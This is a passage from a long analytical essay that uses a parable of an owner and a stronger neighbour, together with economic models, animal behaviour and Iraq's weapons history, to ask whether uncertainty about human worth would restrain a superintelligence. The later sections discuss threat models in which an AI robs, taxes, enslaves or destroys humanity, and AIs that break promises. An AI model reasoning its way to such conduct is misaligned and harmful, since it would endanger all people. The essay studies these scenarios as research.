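Without a rival, even the cousin is no use, because the glaze would be worth just as much to her no matter whom he told. She is then in the position of the single investor who never has to pay, and a superintelligence with no competitor of similar power would be too.

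A seller can also disclose part of an idea and put money at risk on the rest. In *The Sale of Ideas* (2002), Anton and Yao show that buyers can infer from the size of the disclosure how much the seller has withheld, and then compete for it. The seller is paid if the product succeeds and loses the stake if it fails, so sellers with little left to reveal find the contract unattractive. But sellers with no wealth end up disclosing everything without being paid. The owner is in an even worse position, because he would need competing buyers and a stake that his neighbour couldn't seize anyway.

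Stephenson and colleagues propose using tamper-proof computer hardware to remove the need for a rival. The inventor's AI agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent inside the hardware. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. The agents divide the gains evenly, so an inventor with no other use for the idea gets half its value.

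Since no hardware is perfectly secure, the inventor can split the secret among several providers. If a thief needs the help of three of them, and each breach has a 50% chance of being detected, the paper's formula implies that a secret is safe if it is worth up to 21 times the penalty. The hardware may solve Arrow's problem, but it doesn't protect the owner after a successful sale. Once his neighbour has the recipe, she can take back her payment and burn the house.

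### One story at a time

Perhaps the seller can avoid finishing the sale. In the frame story of *The Thousand and One Nights*, a king marries a new wife each day and kills her the next morning. Scheherazade begins a tale on her wedding night and breaks off at dawn, and the king lets her live so that he can hear the end. The next night she finishes it and starts another.

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) formally model gradual release. The seller is an agent who may or may not be competent, and a firm is considering hiring her. She can prove her competence but faces the hold-up problem. They show when she should give away some of the information at the start and sell the rest gradually. She gets only part of its value this way, though a third party would let her get the maximum. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe that part as substantial and assume that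 the information is hard evidence she can divide into pieces.

The result is good for a seller who wants money, because he keeps each payment even if the buyer then walks away. The owner receives days of life instead, and he can't save them up.

This makes a known, finite stock of secrets useless to him. Suppose he knows ten recipes, each worth 20, and his neighbour knows that there are ten. When only one is left, if he tells her, she has no further use for him and burns the house with him in it. If she spares him for a year before he has to tell her, he still has no reason to do so, because he will burn either way. She can foresee this, so she burns the house without waiting for the last recipe.

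When he has two recipes left, telling her one would leave him with one, and he knows she will burn him at that point. So he won't tell her that one either, and she has no reason to wait for it. The same reasoning applies for every number up to ten, so she burns him on the first day, along with recipes worth 200. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts from the last move and works back to the first.

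The argument assumes that both of them know how many recipes he has, that both follow the reasoning to the end, and that he tells her nothing once he has no hope. The arrangement collapses because he can refuse to tell her more. If he would keep telling her one recipe a year for as long as he lived, he would last until he ran out, since each recipe would be well worth a year's wait.

It also stops if she doesn't know how many recipes he has. He then has a reason to tell her even the last one, because she may think there are more and spare him for another year. This is a better use of opacity than hiding what the recipes say, because she can check the quality of everything he has already given her. He doesn't have to persuade her that a closed chest is full, and he has told her nothing false. It works until she suspects that he is running out, perhaps because the recipes get worse. In many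 versions of Scheherazade's story, the king has come to love her by the time the tales end, but the neighbour's payoffs don't include affection.

### Work that isn't finished

A potter's skill, unlike a stock of recipes, can bring the stronger party 2 every year without running out. Its worth to her depends on her discount factor, the value today of a gain of 1 next year. If the factor is 0.9, next year's 2 is worth 1.8 today, the following year's is worth 1.62, and the whole series is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. That is more than the 15 she would get from his ground, so she spares him. If the factor is 0.8, his work is worth only 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, and she burns the house. The two options are worth the same to her when the factor is about 0.87.

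The comparison for a single year gives the same answer. With a discount factor of 0.9, she loses 1.5 by putting off a gain of 15 for a year, and his pots bring her 2. At 0.8 she loses 3, which is more than the pots bring. So she doesn't have to believe he will work forever, as long as each year's pots are worth more to her than having the barn a year sooner.

She might also collect this year's pots and burn the house the same evening. At 0.9, the pots still to come are then worth 18, so she waits, although the break-even point rises to about 0.88. She can't steal next year's pots because nobody has made them yet. He keeps working because she will burn him if he stops. But if he expects her to burn him whatever he does, he won't work, and then she has no reason to spare him. The arrangement lasts only if each expects the other to keep it up.

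It also makes his value easier to test. If she had to decide today whether to keep him forever, and thought he might have no skill, she would need to be at least 75% sure he was a real potter. With a year's trial, she can still burn the house next year if he makes nothing, which is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 to her today. She will therefore keep him if she thinks there is at least a 23% chance that he is a real potter. The sample he shows her is a finished pot, and taking it doesn't teach her to make one.

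This protection weakens if she learns by watching. Arrow's remark that use reveals information also applies to skill, at least to the parts that an observer can copy. If what the potter adds fell by 5% each year as she picked up his methods, it would be below 1.5 after six years, and she would burn the house. If they both foresee that date, the reasoning about the ten recipes applies again, and his protection may end sooner.

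### The commitment problem

The potter with a recipe and no skill could still live if she could make a binding promise to spare him. If he told her the recipe and she spared him, she would have 100 and he would have his life. If he keeps quiet, she gets 15 and he dies. Both prefer the first outcome, but once she knows the recipe, she gains another 15 by killing him. He therefore doesn't believe her promise and keeps quiet, so her power over him leaves her 85 worse off. This is Fearon's commitment problem, in which a party can't bind itself to a promise that it will later gain by breaking.

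If he does new work for her every year, she doesn't need to promise to spare him, because she benefits each year from doing so. A potter with a recipe might create the same incentive by disclosing it without a step that only he can perform.

Other owners could also give her a reason to keep her promise. Suppose ten potters each know a different recipe worth 100, and each will tell her only if she has spared everyone who told her before. Burning the first potter would gain her 15 and lose her nine recipes. But she has no such reason to spare the tenth, so he won't tell her. That leaves her no reason to spare the ninth, and so on back to the first, so the arrangement collapses as the stock of recipes did. It works only if the line of potters has no known end, or if there is some chance that she is the sort of person who keeps promises. Some writers expect an AI to break any promise that no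 longer benefits it, so an owner facing one might not want to rely on that chance.

### A superintelligence that could steal

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) presents a model, first circulated in November 2025, of when a superintelligence would trade with humans instead of robbing them. In the model, the AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Thompson starts with a case in which governments can punish theft, then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

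If governments are too weak but there are several equally strong AIs, people can move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. An AI that cares enough about later years will then take only part of the zinc so that people stay. If a single AI dominates and people have nowhere to go, it still has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in their output. Taking everything would leave them little reason to produce more, so the AI taxes them instead.

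Suppose total theft brings an AI 50 in the first year and 5 in every later year, while a tax brings it 20 every year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the tax is worth 200 and theft is worth 95. The AI prefers the tax if its discount factor is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could therefore backfire.

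The last case is the closest to the owner's. The AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. If the humans produce a surplus, the AI takes everything. They therefore produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if it pays in advance. In Thompson's words, "The ASI cannot take that which does not yet exist." The AI can rob them of the little they have, ignore them, or pay now and receive the zinc later. If the zinc would be worth 40 to the AI on delivery and ignoring the humans is worth 30, it will pay if its discount factor is at least 0.75. Thompson took the logic from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

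Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI doesn't care about the future. This follows from the model, but the model contains no D, because the AI can take more or less of what humans produce but never gains from their absence. In the last case, Thompson assumes that the AI does better by ignoring people who live at subsistence than by robbing them, since it has better uses for its effort. The neighbour, however, would get 15 from burning out a potter who had stopped making pots and nothing from ignoring him. Going on strike would therefore get the potter killed unless the pots he offered were worth at least 15 to her today.

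The stronger party's patience can even work against the weaker party. It protects the potter when the barn is worth 15 once and his pots are worth 2 every year. But if his ground would bring her 3 every year, she would burn him at any discount factor, and the more patient she was, the more she would give up to clear it. An AI that could replace human workers with something more productive on the same land or energy would be in her position.

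A long-lived AI may still be impatient. If it could invest its takings at 25% a year, it would value next year's gains at only 1/1.25, or 0.8, of today's. At that rate, the potter's 2 a year isn't enough, however long the AI expects to last.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit how much it takes, as some rulers have done, because people produce more when they expect to keep more. If people would make 100 under a 30% limit but only 40 under an unlimited tax that took half, the AI would get 30 with the limit instead of 20. But it would have to convince people that it will keep to the limit when they can't punish it for taking more. The advance payment has a similar problem. Thompson assumes that if humans fail to deliver, the AI can recover only what little they have left, so they must already have used up the payment or put it out of the AI's reach. Otherwise the AI could pay for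 the zinc, wait for delivery, and take the payment back.

The AI can't steal pots that nobody has made, but it may be able to force people to make them. Thompson accepts that enslavement fits the model, and argues that a patient AI would feed, heal and educate its slaves if that increased what they produced. The slaves would survive, and so far the owner of the chest has asked only for survival.

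## Does the unknown look valuable or dangerous? Evidence from animals and states

So far we have assumed that the worst the neighbour could find is an empty chest. But it might also hold something dangerous, such as gunpowder or blankets from a house with smallpox, and she has to allow for that as long as it is shut.

### When the chest may be dangerous

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chest is empty, a 10% chance that its contents are worth 100 units to her, and a 10% chance that they will do her 100 units of harm if she leaves the owner alone. She can remove that danger by burning the house.

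| | Valuable (10%) | Dangerous (10%) | Empty (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the owner for good | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy now | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait a year, learn, then decide | 99 | 14 | 14 | 22.5 |

Keeping the owner is worth nothing on average, so she burns the house if she has to decide today. Let q be the chance that the contents are dangerous and H the harm they would do her. She spares him only if pV − qH is at least D. Without the possibility of danger, an owner at p = 0.3 was safe by a wide margin, but with H at 100, he dies if q is above 0.15.

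Waiting still brings her 22.5, as it did at p = 0.1 when the chest couldn't hurt her, because she finds out in time and burns the dangerous chests. But a dangerous chest may do its damage before she finds out. If the chance of that during the year is h, waiting brings her 22.5 − 10h, so she waits only if h is below 75%. If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the limit falls to 7.5%. Waiting can still be the better choice when the possible harm is about as large as the possible gain, but when the harm is much larger, waiting is better only if she is fairly sure of some warning.

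Danger also makes a heavy lid less useful. At p = 0.3, she would pay a locksmith up to 10.5 to look inside a chest that was either valuable or empty. If there is also a 10% chance of gunpowder, she still spares the owner when she can't look, since keeping him is worth 20. But looking is now worth 20.5 to her, because it may save her from an explosion as well as gain her the ground. A locksmith's fee of 11, which was enough to deter her before, no longer protects him.

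He may be able to prove the chest is harmless without showing what is in it. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, keeping him is worth only 10. If a dog that can smell gunpowder finds none in the chest, q falls to zero and p rises to 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, so she spares him. But once all harmless owners can borrow the dog, she will suspect anyone who refuses to use it.

So far the danger to her has come from leaving him alone. Gunpowder under the floorboards that explodes if she burns the house has the opposite effect. At p = 0.1, a 5% chance of an explosion in which she would lose 100 reduces her average gain from burning the house from 15 to 10, so she spares him. The same rumour of gunpowder can therefore protect him or lead her to attack, depending on whether she expects the gunpowder to hurt her if she attacks or if she doesn't.

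### Infants of uncertain paternity

The closest natural parallel to hidden worth comes from animals whose males kill infants. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* traces the leading explanation for these killings to Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who studied Hanuman langur monkeys at Abu in India. Each troop had one breeding male, whom bachelors regularly tried to overthrow. Whenever one succeeded, nursing infants soon disappeared. Hrdy or a local informant saw only a few of the fatal attacks, and she inferred the rest. She proposed that a mother who loses her infant becomes sexually receptive sooner, which lets the new male father her next one during what may be a short tenure.

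This explanation now covers many species. *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, citing work by Lukas and Huchard, reports that infanticide is common in mammals that live in groups with several females per male, where dominant males father most of the young but soon lose their position. When a coalition of male lions takes over a pride, for example, it often kills the previous males' cubs.

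In the model's terms, D is what the male gains from the mother's earlier return to breeding, V is what he would lose by killing his own offspring, and p is the chance that he is the father. *Women's Estrus and Extended Sexuality* explains that a male who didn't mate with the mother before the birth can rule himself out as the father. Some researchers think this is why females of certain species also mate when they can't conceive. If a mother has mated with every adult male in the group, none of them can be sure the infant isn't his.

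A female can protect her infant from only a limited number of males, because it has one father and the males' chances of paternity, if accurate, add up to 100%. In the running example, each male needs at least a 15% chance to spare the infant, so she can protect it from at most six males. She might give a dominant male a 40% chance and four others 15% each.

*Concealed Fertility and Extended Female Sexuality in a Non-Human Primate (Macaca assamensis)* (Fürtbauer, Heistermann and colleagues, 2011) describes signals that could produce such a division. Females of many primate species give imprecise cues of when they are fertile. These cues concentrate paternity on dominant males but leave other males some chance, which may both reduce infanticide and encourage males to care for the young. A few species seem to hide their fertility more completely. Female Assamese macaques, which the team observed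 in the wild over two mating seasons, have neither the prominent swellings nor the mating calls of some other monkeys.

Male langurs don't need to know that a mother is hiding who the father is. If males that spared the infants of their former mates left more descendants, natural selection could spread that behaviour without any reasoning on their part. A mother therefore avoids the owner's problem with silence, because males infer nothing from her failure to reveal the father. The uncertainty is also about the infant's worth, not about danger. Another male's infant may delay a male's own breeding, but it won't injure him.

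Confusion about paternity gives the least protection in the situation Hrdy described, where the killer is a newcomer who can't have fathered the infants already in the troop. A pregnant female might still mate with him and leave him in doubt about the infant she is carrying, if he can't tell she is pregnant. The evidence on whether males can tell is mixed. *Multimodal Advertisement of Pregnancy in Free-Ranging Female Japanese Macaques (Macaca fuscata)* cites studies in which male langurs and Assamese macaques seemed to recognise pregnancy to some extent, while female long-tailed and Barbary macaques may conceal it. Many earlier reports of mating during pregnancy lacked hormone tests to confirm the pregnancies.

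Mating outside the fertile period may have other causes. Female rhesus macaques and common marmosets rarely initiate it, and may accept a persistent male because resisting him repeatedly would be worse for them than mating. Mating during pregnancy could also be a by-product with no function.

Males sometimes spare young that another male almost certainly fathered. *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot* (Beissinger and Berg, 2024) reports on a long-term study of a small parrot in Venezuela. Most attacks on chicks came from pairs without a nest that were trying to drive the parents out and take the cavity. But at nests where a parent had died, stepparents adopted the chicks as often as they killed them. Males that adopted went on to nest with the widow and started breeding younger than their competitors. These chicks seem to have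 survived because their mother was valuable to the male as a mate.

Paternity confusion is still the best example here of uncertainty protecting something whose worth is hidden. But there is stronger evidence that males kill infants they can't have fathered than that females evolved to confuse males about paternity.

### Harvests that rulers couldn't measure

Rulers who live on taxes have little reason to kill farmers, but they can take most of the harvest and evict anyone who seems lazy. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman argue in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (2017) that farmers kept more of their harvest, and held their land more securely, where rulers found it hard to tell how good the growing conditions had been.

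In their model, a plot yields a large harvest only if the farmer works hard and conditions are good. The landlord sees the harvest and a signal about the conditions, but not how hard the farmer works. He can reward large harvests with a bonus, and he can evict a farmer whose harvest is small when the signal indicates a good year. If the signal is wrong, he loses a diligent tenant and has to train another.

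Mayshar and colleagues give a numerical example in which conditions are good four years in five, the average harvest is 1, and each eviction costs the landlord 2. If the signal is right less than about 84% of the time, the landlord never evicts, and the farmer receives 0.70 a year on average. If the signal is always right, the farmer receives only 0.63, because the threat of eviction replaces most of the bonus. Just above 84%, a farmer who works hard receives about 0.64 and has a 3% chance each year of being evicted through bad luck.

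They apply the model to three regions of the ancient Near East. In Egypt, the Nile flooded each irrigation basin fairly evenly, so neighbouring farmers faced much the same conditions, and officials recorded the height of the flood. The land belonged nominally to the pharaoh, and the few private leases that survive ran for one year. In northern Mesopotamia, rainfall and terrain varied from place to place, and many families owned the fields they worked. (They weren't safe from everyone, since small landholders regularly lost their land to rich families through debt.)

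Southern Mesopotamia offers a closer parallel to the owner of the chest. Farmers there depended on a complicated network of canals. The local elites who ran it knew what the fields could produce, but a distant king didn't, so a conqueror needed their cooperation to collect taxes. Sargon of Akkad united the region in about 2350 BCE and appointed royal officials to serve alongside the traditional rulers of the cities he conquered. His state lasted less than two centuries. Mayshar and colleagues think that local knowledge kept the elites in power but helped their tenants less, because the elites could see what the tenants produced.

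The rulers in these cases knew that the farmers and local managers were worth keeping, but couldn't see how much more they could take. The evidence therefore supports opacity as a way to get better terms, as the rich owners did when they kept 40 because their neighbour demanded only 20. It doesn't support opacity as a way to change a decision to destroy. The farmers also had little choice about how opaque they were. In the model, geography determines the accuracy of the signal, although farmers could influence it by choosing different crops.

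Other explanations fit some of the same history. Some scholars attribute the strength of the Egyptian state to the surrounding deserts, which kept peasants from fleeing. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this fits Egypt but say it doesn't explain the differences within Mesopotamia. They also count the southern elites' control of water as a form of transparency, although an official who can cut off a farmer's water has power over the farmer even if he knows little about the crop. Because few details of ancient Egyptian tenancy survive, historians rely partly on evidence from the medieval period to the nineteenth century.

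Three regions are too few to separate these causes, but later cases give the theory some support. Mayshar and colleagues cite Huning and Wahl, who found that medieval German territories were larger where the soil was more uniform and rulers could judge it more easily. They also cite research on eastern Congo that complicates the case for hiding. When the price of coltan rose, a single armed group took control of the areas that produced it and fighting between rival groups stopped, because the ore is bulky and easy to tax. A rise in the price of gold, which miners can conceal more easily, had no such effect. A stronger party may have a reason to protect people it can easily tax from other robbers.

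### Weapons that may not exist

Scholars of conflict know much more about hidden weapons than about hidden worth. Because weapons are threats, these cases are better evidence of how stronger parties react to doubt than of whether they would preserve something useful.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. Some leaders of the big power would attack in any case, and others never would. The rest, the paper's "opportunists", attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed.

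Suppose the owners have no chests, but some may have guns. The neighbour gains 15 by burning out an unarmed owner and loses 35 if he turns out to be armed. If she can't tell who has a gun, attacking gains her nothing on average once 30% are armed, so her uncertainty lets thirty guns protect a hundred owners. If the guns are on display, she burns out the unarmed owners, so all hundred want a gun.

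But some owners have to keep buying guns. If the neighbour never attacked, no owner would buy one, and she would soon have nothing to fear. Suppose a gun costs 2 and would save its owner 20 in an attack. He buys one only if he thinks the chance of an attack is at least one in ten. In equilibrium, thirty of the hundred owners have guns and she attacks ten owners, about three of whom are armed. If guns were visible, all hundred owners would buy one and she would attack nobody.

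Grossman's reasoning about silence suggests that armed owners would show their guns, exposing everyone else as unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström avoid this result by adding a small chance that the leader of the small power is "crazy" and might pass weapons to terrorists. Such a leader values weapons more, so he gains more by avoiding an attack. If a leader reveals weapons, the big power may therefore conclude that he is crazy and attack. Armed and unarmed leaders both refuse inspections as a result, although the model also has an equilibrium in which they always disclose. Since the inspectors are perfectly reliable and cost very little, a small power refuses them only because of how the big power might respond.

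Who benefits depends largely on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't seek them even under inspections, ambiguity can't help the big power. At intermediate costs, every type of big power prefers ambiguity, because it makes the small power less likely to arm. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably seek them anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections. Even when ambiguity helps the big power, it may leave the small power worse off, because an opportunist may attack without realising that the small power is armed.

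Doubt has a different effect when the weapon isn't finished. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study states that can secretly invest in weapons that would later shift the balance of power. If the stronger state could see such an investment as soon as it began, the threat of attack would deter the weaker state from investing, and there would be peace. If the stronger state can't see it, the weaker one may be tempted to finish the weapon before revealing it. Knowing this, the stronger state may attack without conclusive evidence.

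The weapons in the two models correspond to the two kinds of gunpowder. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the main danger is that the small power already has weapons to defend itself, so doubt discourages an opportunist from attacking. In Debs and Monteiro's, the danger grows while the stronger party waits, so even a small chance that a weapon is being built can be enough to prompt an attack. If the chance of treasure makes keeping an owner worth 30 to his neighbour, a 1% chance that he is building something that will cause her a loss of 2,000 reduces that value to 10, and she burns the house.

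### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and a serious nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. According to Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Saddam Hussein agreed after the war to give up the weapons but tried to hide some from United Nations inspectors. After they caught his government lying, he had the remaining weapons destroyed in secret, with no records to prove it. By the end of the decade, Iraq had dismantled its programmes completely. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons.

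In a guest post about their theory, Debs and Monteiro argue that Washington mainly wanted to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had made American leaders less confident that intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and more worried that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. Saddam let inspectors back in under pressure in 2002, but their findings were ambiguous. American leaders expected a war to be a far smaller burden than deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq, so they were willing to act on a small chance that Iraq would get nuclear weapons.

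North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States didn't invade. Debs and Monteiro argue that this was because North Korea could inflict heavy losses with conventional weapons, and that a bomb would have made less difference because American options were already limited. A known ability to retaliate seems to have protected North Korea better than doubt about its weapons protected Iraq.

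Many people have believed that Saddam cultivated that doubt. Baliga and Sjöström treat Iraq as an example of "deterrence by doubt". They cite a report that he refused to remove all suspicion because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and the interrogator concluded that he had wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

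Later research makes this doubtful. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders had no good way to disclose the truth, because further revelations and continued denial both made an end to sanctions unlikely. The leaders also struggled to control their own officials. Helfont quotes Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that they did not try to deter anyone through "calculated ambiguity". He adds that scholars have found no evidence of such a strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later retreated from it. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

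*Sanctions with Inspectors* also finds no new evidence of a bluff, but places more of the blame on the governments pressuring Iraq. Iraqi officials tried to admit only what those governments already knew, because they feared that revealing anything new would bring more punishment. They also came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did. By 1998, the Clinton administration had made clear that it wanted Saddam removed, so he had little to gain even from complete honesty.

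Inspection also threatened Saddam's personal security. Helfont describes research by Gregory Koblentz on the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected Saddam from coups. Saddam had also put it in charge of hiding weapons after the Gulf War, so he couldn't fully explain the old deception without opening the agency to inspectors. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection programme and was trying to overthrow him. When he refused, analysts in Washington assumed that he was hiding weapons. An owner with nothing valuable might similarly refuse inspection because it would expose how he protects himself.

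If Saddam was bluffing about having weapons of mass destruction, the bluff failed against the United States, whatever effect it had on Iran. If he wasn't, which the newer research makes more likely, Iraq shows how hard it can be for a state to prove it has no hidden weapons, especially after lying about them. Either way, doubt about whether Iraq was dangerous may have helped bring down its leaders, whereas doubt about whether it was valuable might have protected them.

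Whether proof that Saddam had no weapons would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks the war was meant to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the United States had enough to gain from overthrowing Saddam even without the weapons, and such proof might not have stopped it.

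Iraq's earlier nuclear programme shows that a state can hide a danger for some time. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by pursuing nuclear weapons in secret. Israeli intelligence first heard about the hidden enrichment work in 1989, and the United States learned its full extent only after the Gulf War. The war destroyed much of the programme, but it began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Unlike a party hiding its worth, a party hiding a danger does best if nobody suspects the danger exists.

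### A known ability to build a bomb

Some states try to deter attack through their ability to make nuclear weapons, without building or hiding one. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, calls this attempt to get some of the benefits of nuclear weapons "latent nuclear deterrence". He thinks it is most likely to work if a country can produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, can reassure others that it isn't set on building a bomb, and has enough at stake to make its threats believable. He considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed.

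These countries rely on other states knowing what they can do. They would gain little by making others doubt whether they could enrich uranium, and if others suspected a secret weapons programme, they would lose the reassurance that Fuhrmann considers necessary. An owner who wanted to copy them would show his neighbour that he could make gunpowder and let her check that he hadn't made any.

Iran is a warning about latent deterrence. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, the analyst Eric Brewer said he was confident that no country would look at Iran and see a successful case of it. Fuhrmann's second condition may help explain why Iran differs from his favourable examples, because the ability to build weapons looks much more threatening when a country's enemies expect it to build them. But those examples are mostly predictions, and all three countries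 are American allies, so it would be hard to tell whether latent deterrence or the alliance had protected them.

None of these cases has a power gap like the one people fear between humans and a superintelligence. Pharaohs lived on what their peasants grew, and male langurs can't have offspring without the females whose infants they threaten. Even the United States expected some losses from a war with Iraq, and its analysts had to guess what other humans were hiding. A superintelligence might not need humans for anything, and might be much better at working out what they had.

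## The case that uncertainty about humans would restrain a superintelligence

Some writers think a superintelligence would spare humans because it couldn't rule out wanting them later. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, makes this case at greatest length and addresses the AI directly. An AI that is still learning should expect its opinion of humans to change, and it couldn't undo their extinction. Turchin writes, "The world picture may change and you may need humanity again." He therefore asks the AI to put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. Keeping humans alive until then would take almost none of its resources.

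This is the argument from quasi-option value, with the AI as the neighbour and humanity as the owner of the chest. But writers who make it usually give other reasons too, some of which are unrelated to what humans are worth.

### From a forum thread to open letters

An early thread on the forum LessWrong, *Wanted: "The AIs Will Need Humans" Arguments*, suggests that little had been written on the subject. It was posted during a survey of responses to the risks of advanced AI, which had turned up only two sources for the claim that AI would always need something humans have. One was Samuel Butler's 1863 argument that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The request was for more arguments that an AI would lose something it could never replace if it killed humans, and it excluded the familiar point that an AI might gain by trading with them.

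One commenter answered that many superintelligences would study their own origins closely, because this would help them guess what kinds of aliens they might meet. Another reported an interview in which the novelist Vernor Vinge described humanity as a kind of backup system that would eventually build superintelligence again if all the machines went away.

Turchin collected about forty arguments like these in a message and published it for a future AI to read. The message is mainly for a "Young AI", one that has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. Many of the arguments resemble Pascal's wager, because each describes something unlikely that would matter enormously if true. Turchin hopes that together they will outweigh the little an AI would lose by leaving people alive. He calls the message a last line of defence, and estimates that it has about a 1% chance of making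 a dangerous AI safer.

The 2023 open letter to a future superintelligence drew on Turchin's message. Both the letter and Chakrabarti's revision tell an AI planning to turn planets into computers to "expect that you will learn a lot more than you do now". Chakrabarti grants that the AI probably already knows these arguments and can refute them, and asks it only to wait, perhaps for hundreds of years.

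### Information, unforeseen uses and onlookers

One argument is that humans hold information the AI hasn't yet extracted. According to Turchin, each person has a great deal of unique information, which the AI could preserve with few resources but could almost never reconstruct. He also expects the AI to simulate human history to estimate how likely its own development was and what sorts of AI other civilisations might build. It would have less to work from if it had killed everyone early on. Chakrabarti similarly argues that humans are valuable as data because they are an actual case of an advanced species that evolved. On this view, humans certainly hold information the AI could use, but the AI is unsure how much it would gain by extracting it. Once it has extracted the information, it no longer has this reason to spare anyone.

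A different claim is that humans may prove useful in ways nobody has foreseen. While writing his message, Turchin kept thinking of new reasons to preserve people, and he infers that a cleverer reader would find many more. Chakrabarti suggests that a few people among billions may have ideas unlike anything in the AI's training, and that the AI might want to preserve more than one way of thinking. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who otherwise expects AI to wipe out humanity, can imagine one role for survivors, as caretakers who are the AI's last line of defence. These examples can't establish the claim, because a use that somebody has named is no longer unforeseen. Critics doubt that there are any uses to find. *Will AI Find Us Useful to Keep Around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that happy, healthy and free people are the most efficient solution to almost no problem.

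An AI could also imagine unforeseen reasons to regret having spared humans. Turchin answers that the AI could act on those reasons when it found them, but couldn't undo an extinction. This is a good answer as long as humans can't do the AI serious harm before it changes its mind.

Other arguments concern who may be watching. The AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people, or it might one day meet aliens who judge it by what became of its creators. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a message asking aliens to favour any AI that has treated its creators well, and promising to do the same for theirs. These possibilities may give an AI some reason for restraint, but it would have the same reason if it knew that humans were worthless to it, so hiding what humans are worth does not strengthen these arguments.

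### The argument from complexity

An AI that wanted only information from humans might copy it and then dispose of them. *AI Needs Us?*, another forum essay, argues that this wouldn't work because humans are too complex to learn about except by keeping them. The essay assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible.

The essay begins by observing that a model leaves things out, as a map leaves out most of a city. It then turns to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a truly random string may have no description shorter than itself. The essay suggests that a human life may be like the random string, so that any program that captured all of it would be as long as the life.

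Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Small causes can also have large effects. The essay cites the physicist Michael Berry's work on colliding billiard balls. Predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. If human society is anything like this, even a superintelligence would have to watch it to find out what happens.

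The AI could try to build a simulation detailed enough to behave like the original. But the simulated people might then be conscious, in which case switching them off would amount to killing them. The essay takes this "simming problem" from the novels of Iain M. Banks. According to the essay, a rougher model would do for routine purposes but would miss rare events, such as an unexpected invention or a shift in culture.

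If this is right, humanity is more like the potter than a chest, because the potter's neighbour had to keep him alive to get next year's pots. That would help with a weakness in the claim about information, because the AI could never finish extracting it. But the surprises also have to be worth something to the AI, and complexity doesn't show that they are. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. A list of ten thousand coin tosses may have no description shorter than itself, yet few people would value more tosses.

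A commenter similarly objected that an AI bent on maximal learning would also have to compute the digits of pi forever, and could use the atoms in human bodies to do it. The essay's author replied that a superintelligence would rather study something more complex. This assumes something about what the AI wants, which doesn't follow from information theory. The simming problem also helps only if the AI objects to killing conscious beings, and that objection would already protect real humans better. An AI that didn't object could run a detailed copy of a society and be surprised by the copy instead.

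### What sparing humans would cost

The best part of the case is that sparing humans would take few resources, which reduces how much they have to be worth to an AI. Turchin starts from the International Space Station, which weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, or 50 tons per person. He assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person, so a habitat for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up only half of the solid material that is easy to reach in the inner Solar System, so the habitat would use less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

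Eliezer Yudkowsky, an opponent of the argument, also finds that sparing the Earth's sunlight would take very little from an AI. In *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about one part in 2.2 billion. He doesn't think the AI would leave the gap just because the loss is so small, any more than a billionaire gives $77 to whoever asks.

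Suppose the AI thinks humans might turn out to be worth a millionth of all its resources. The threshold for sparing them is again p = D/V.

| What it gives up by sparing humans | Share of its resources (D) | Chance of their being valuable that it needs (p) |
|---|---|---|
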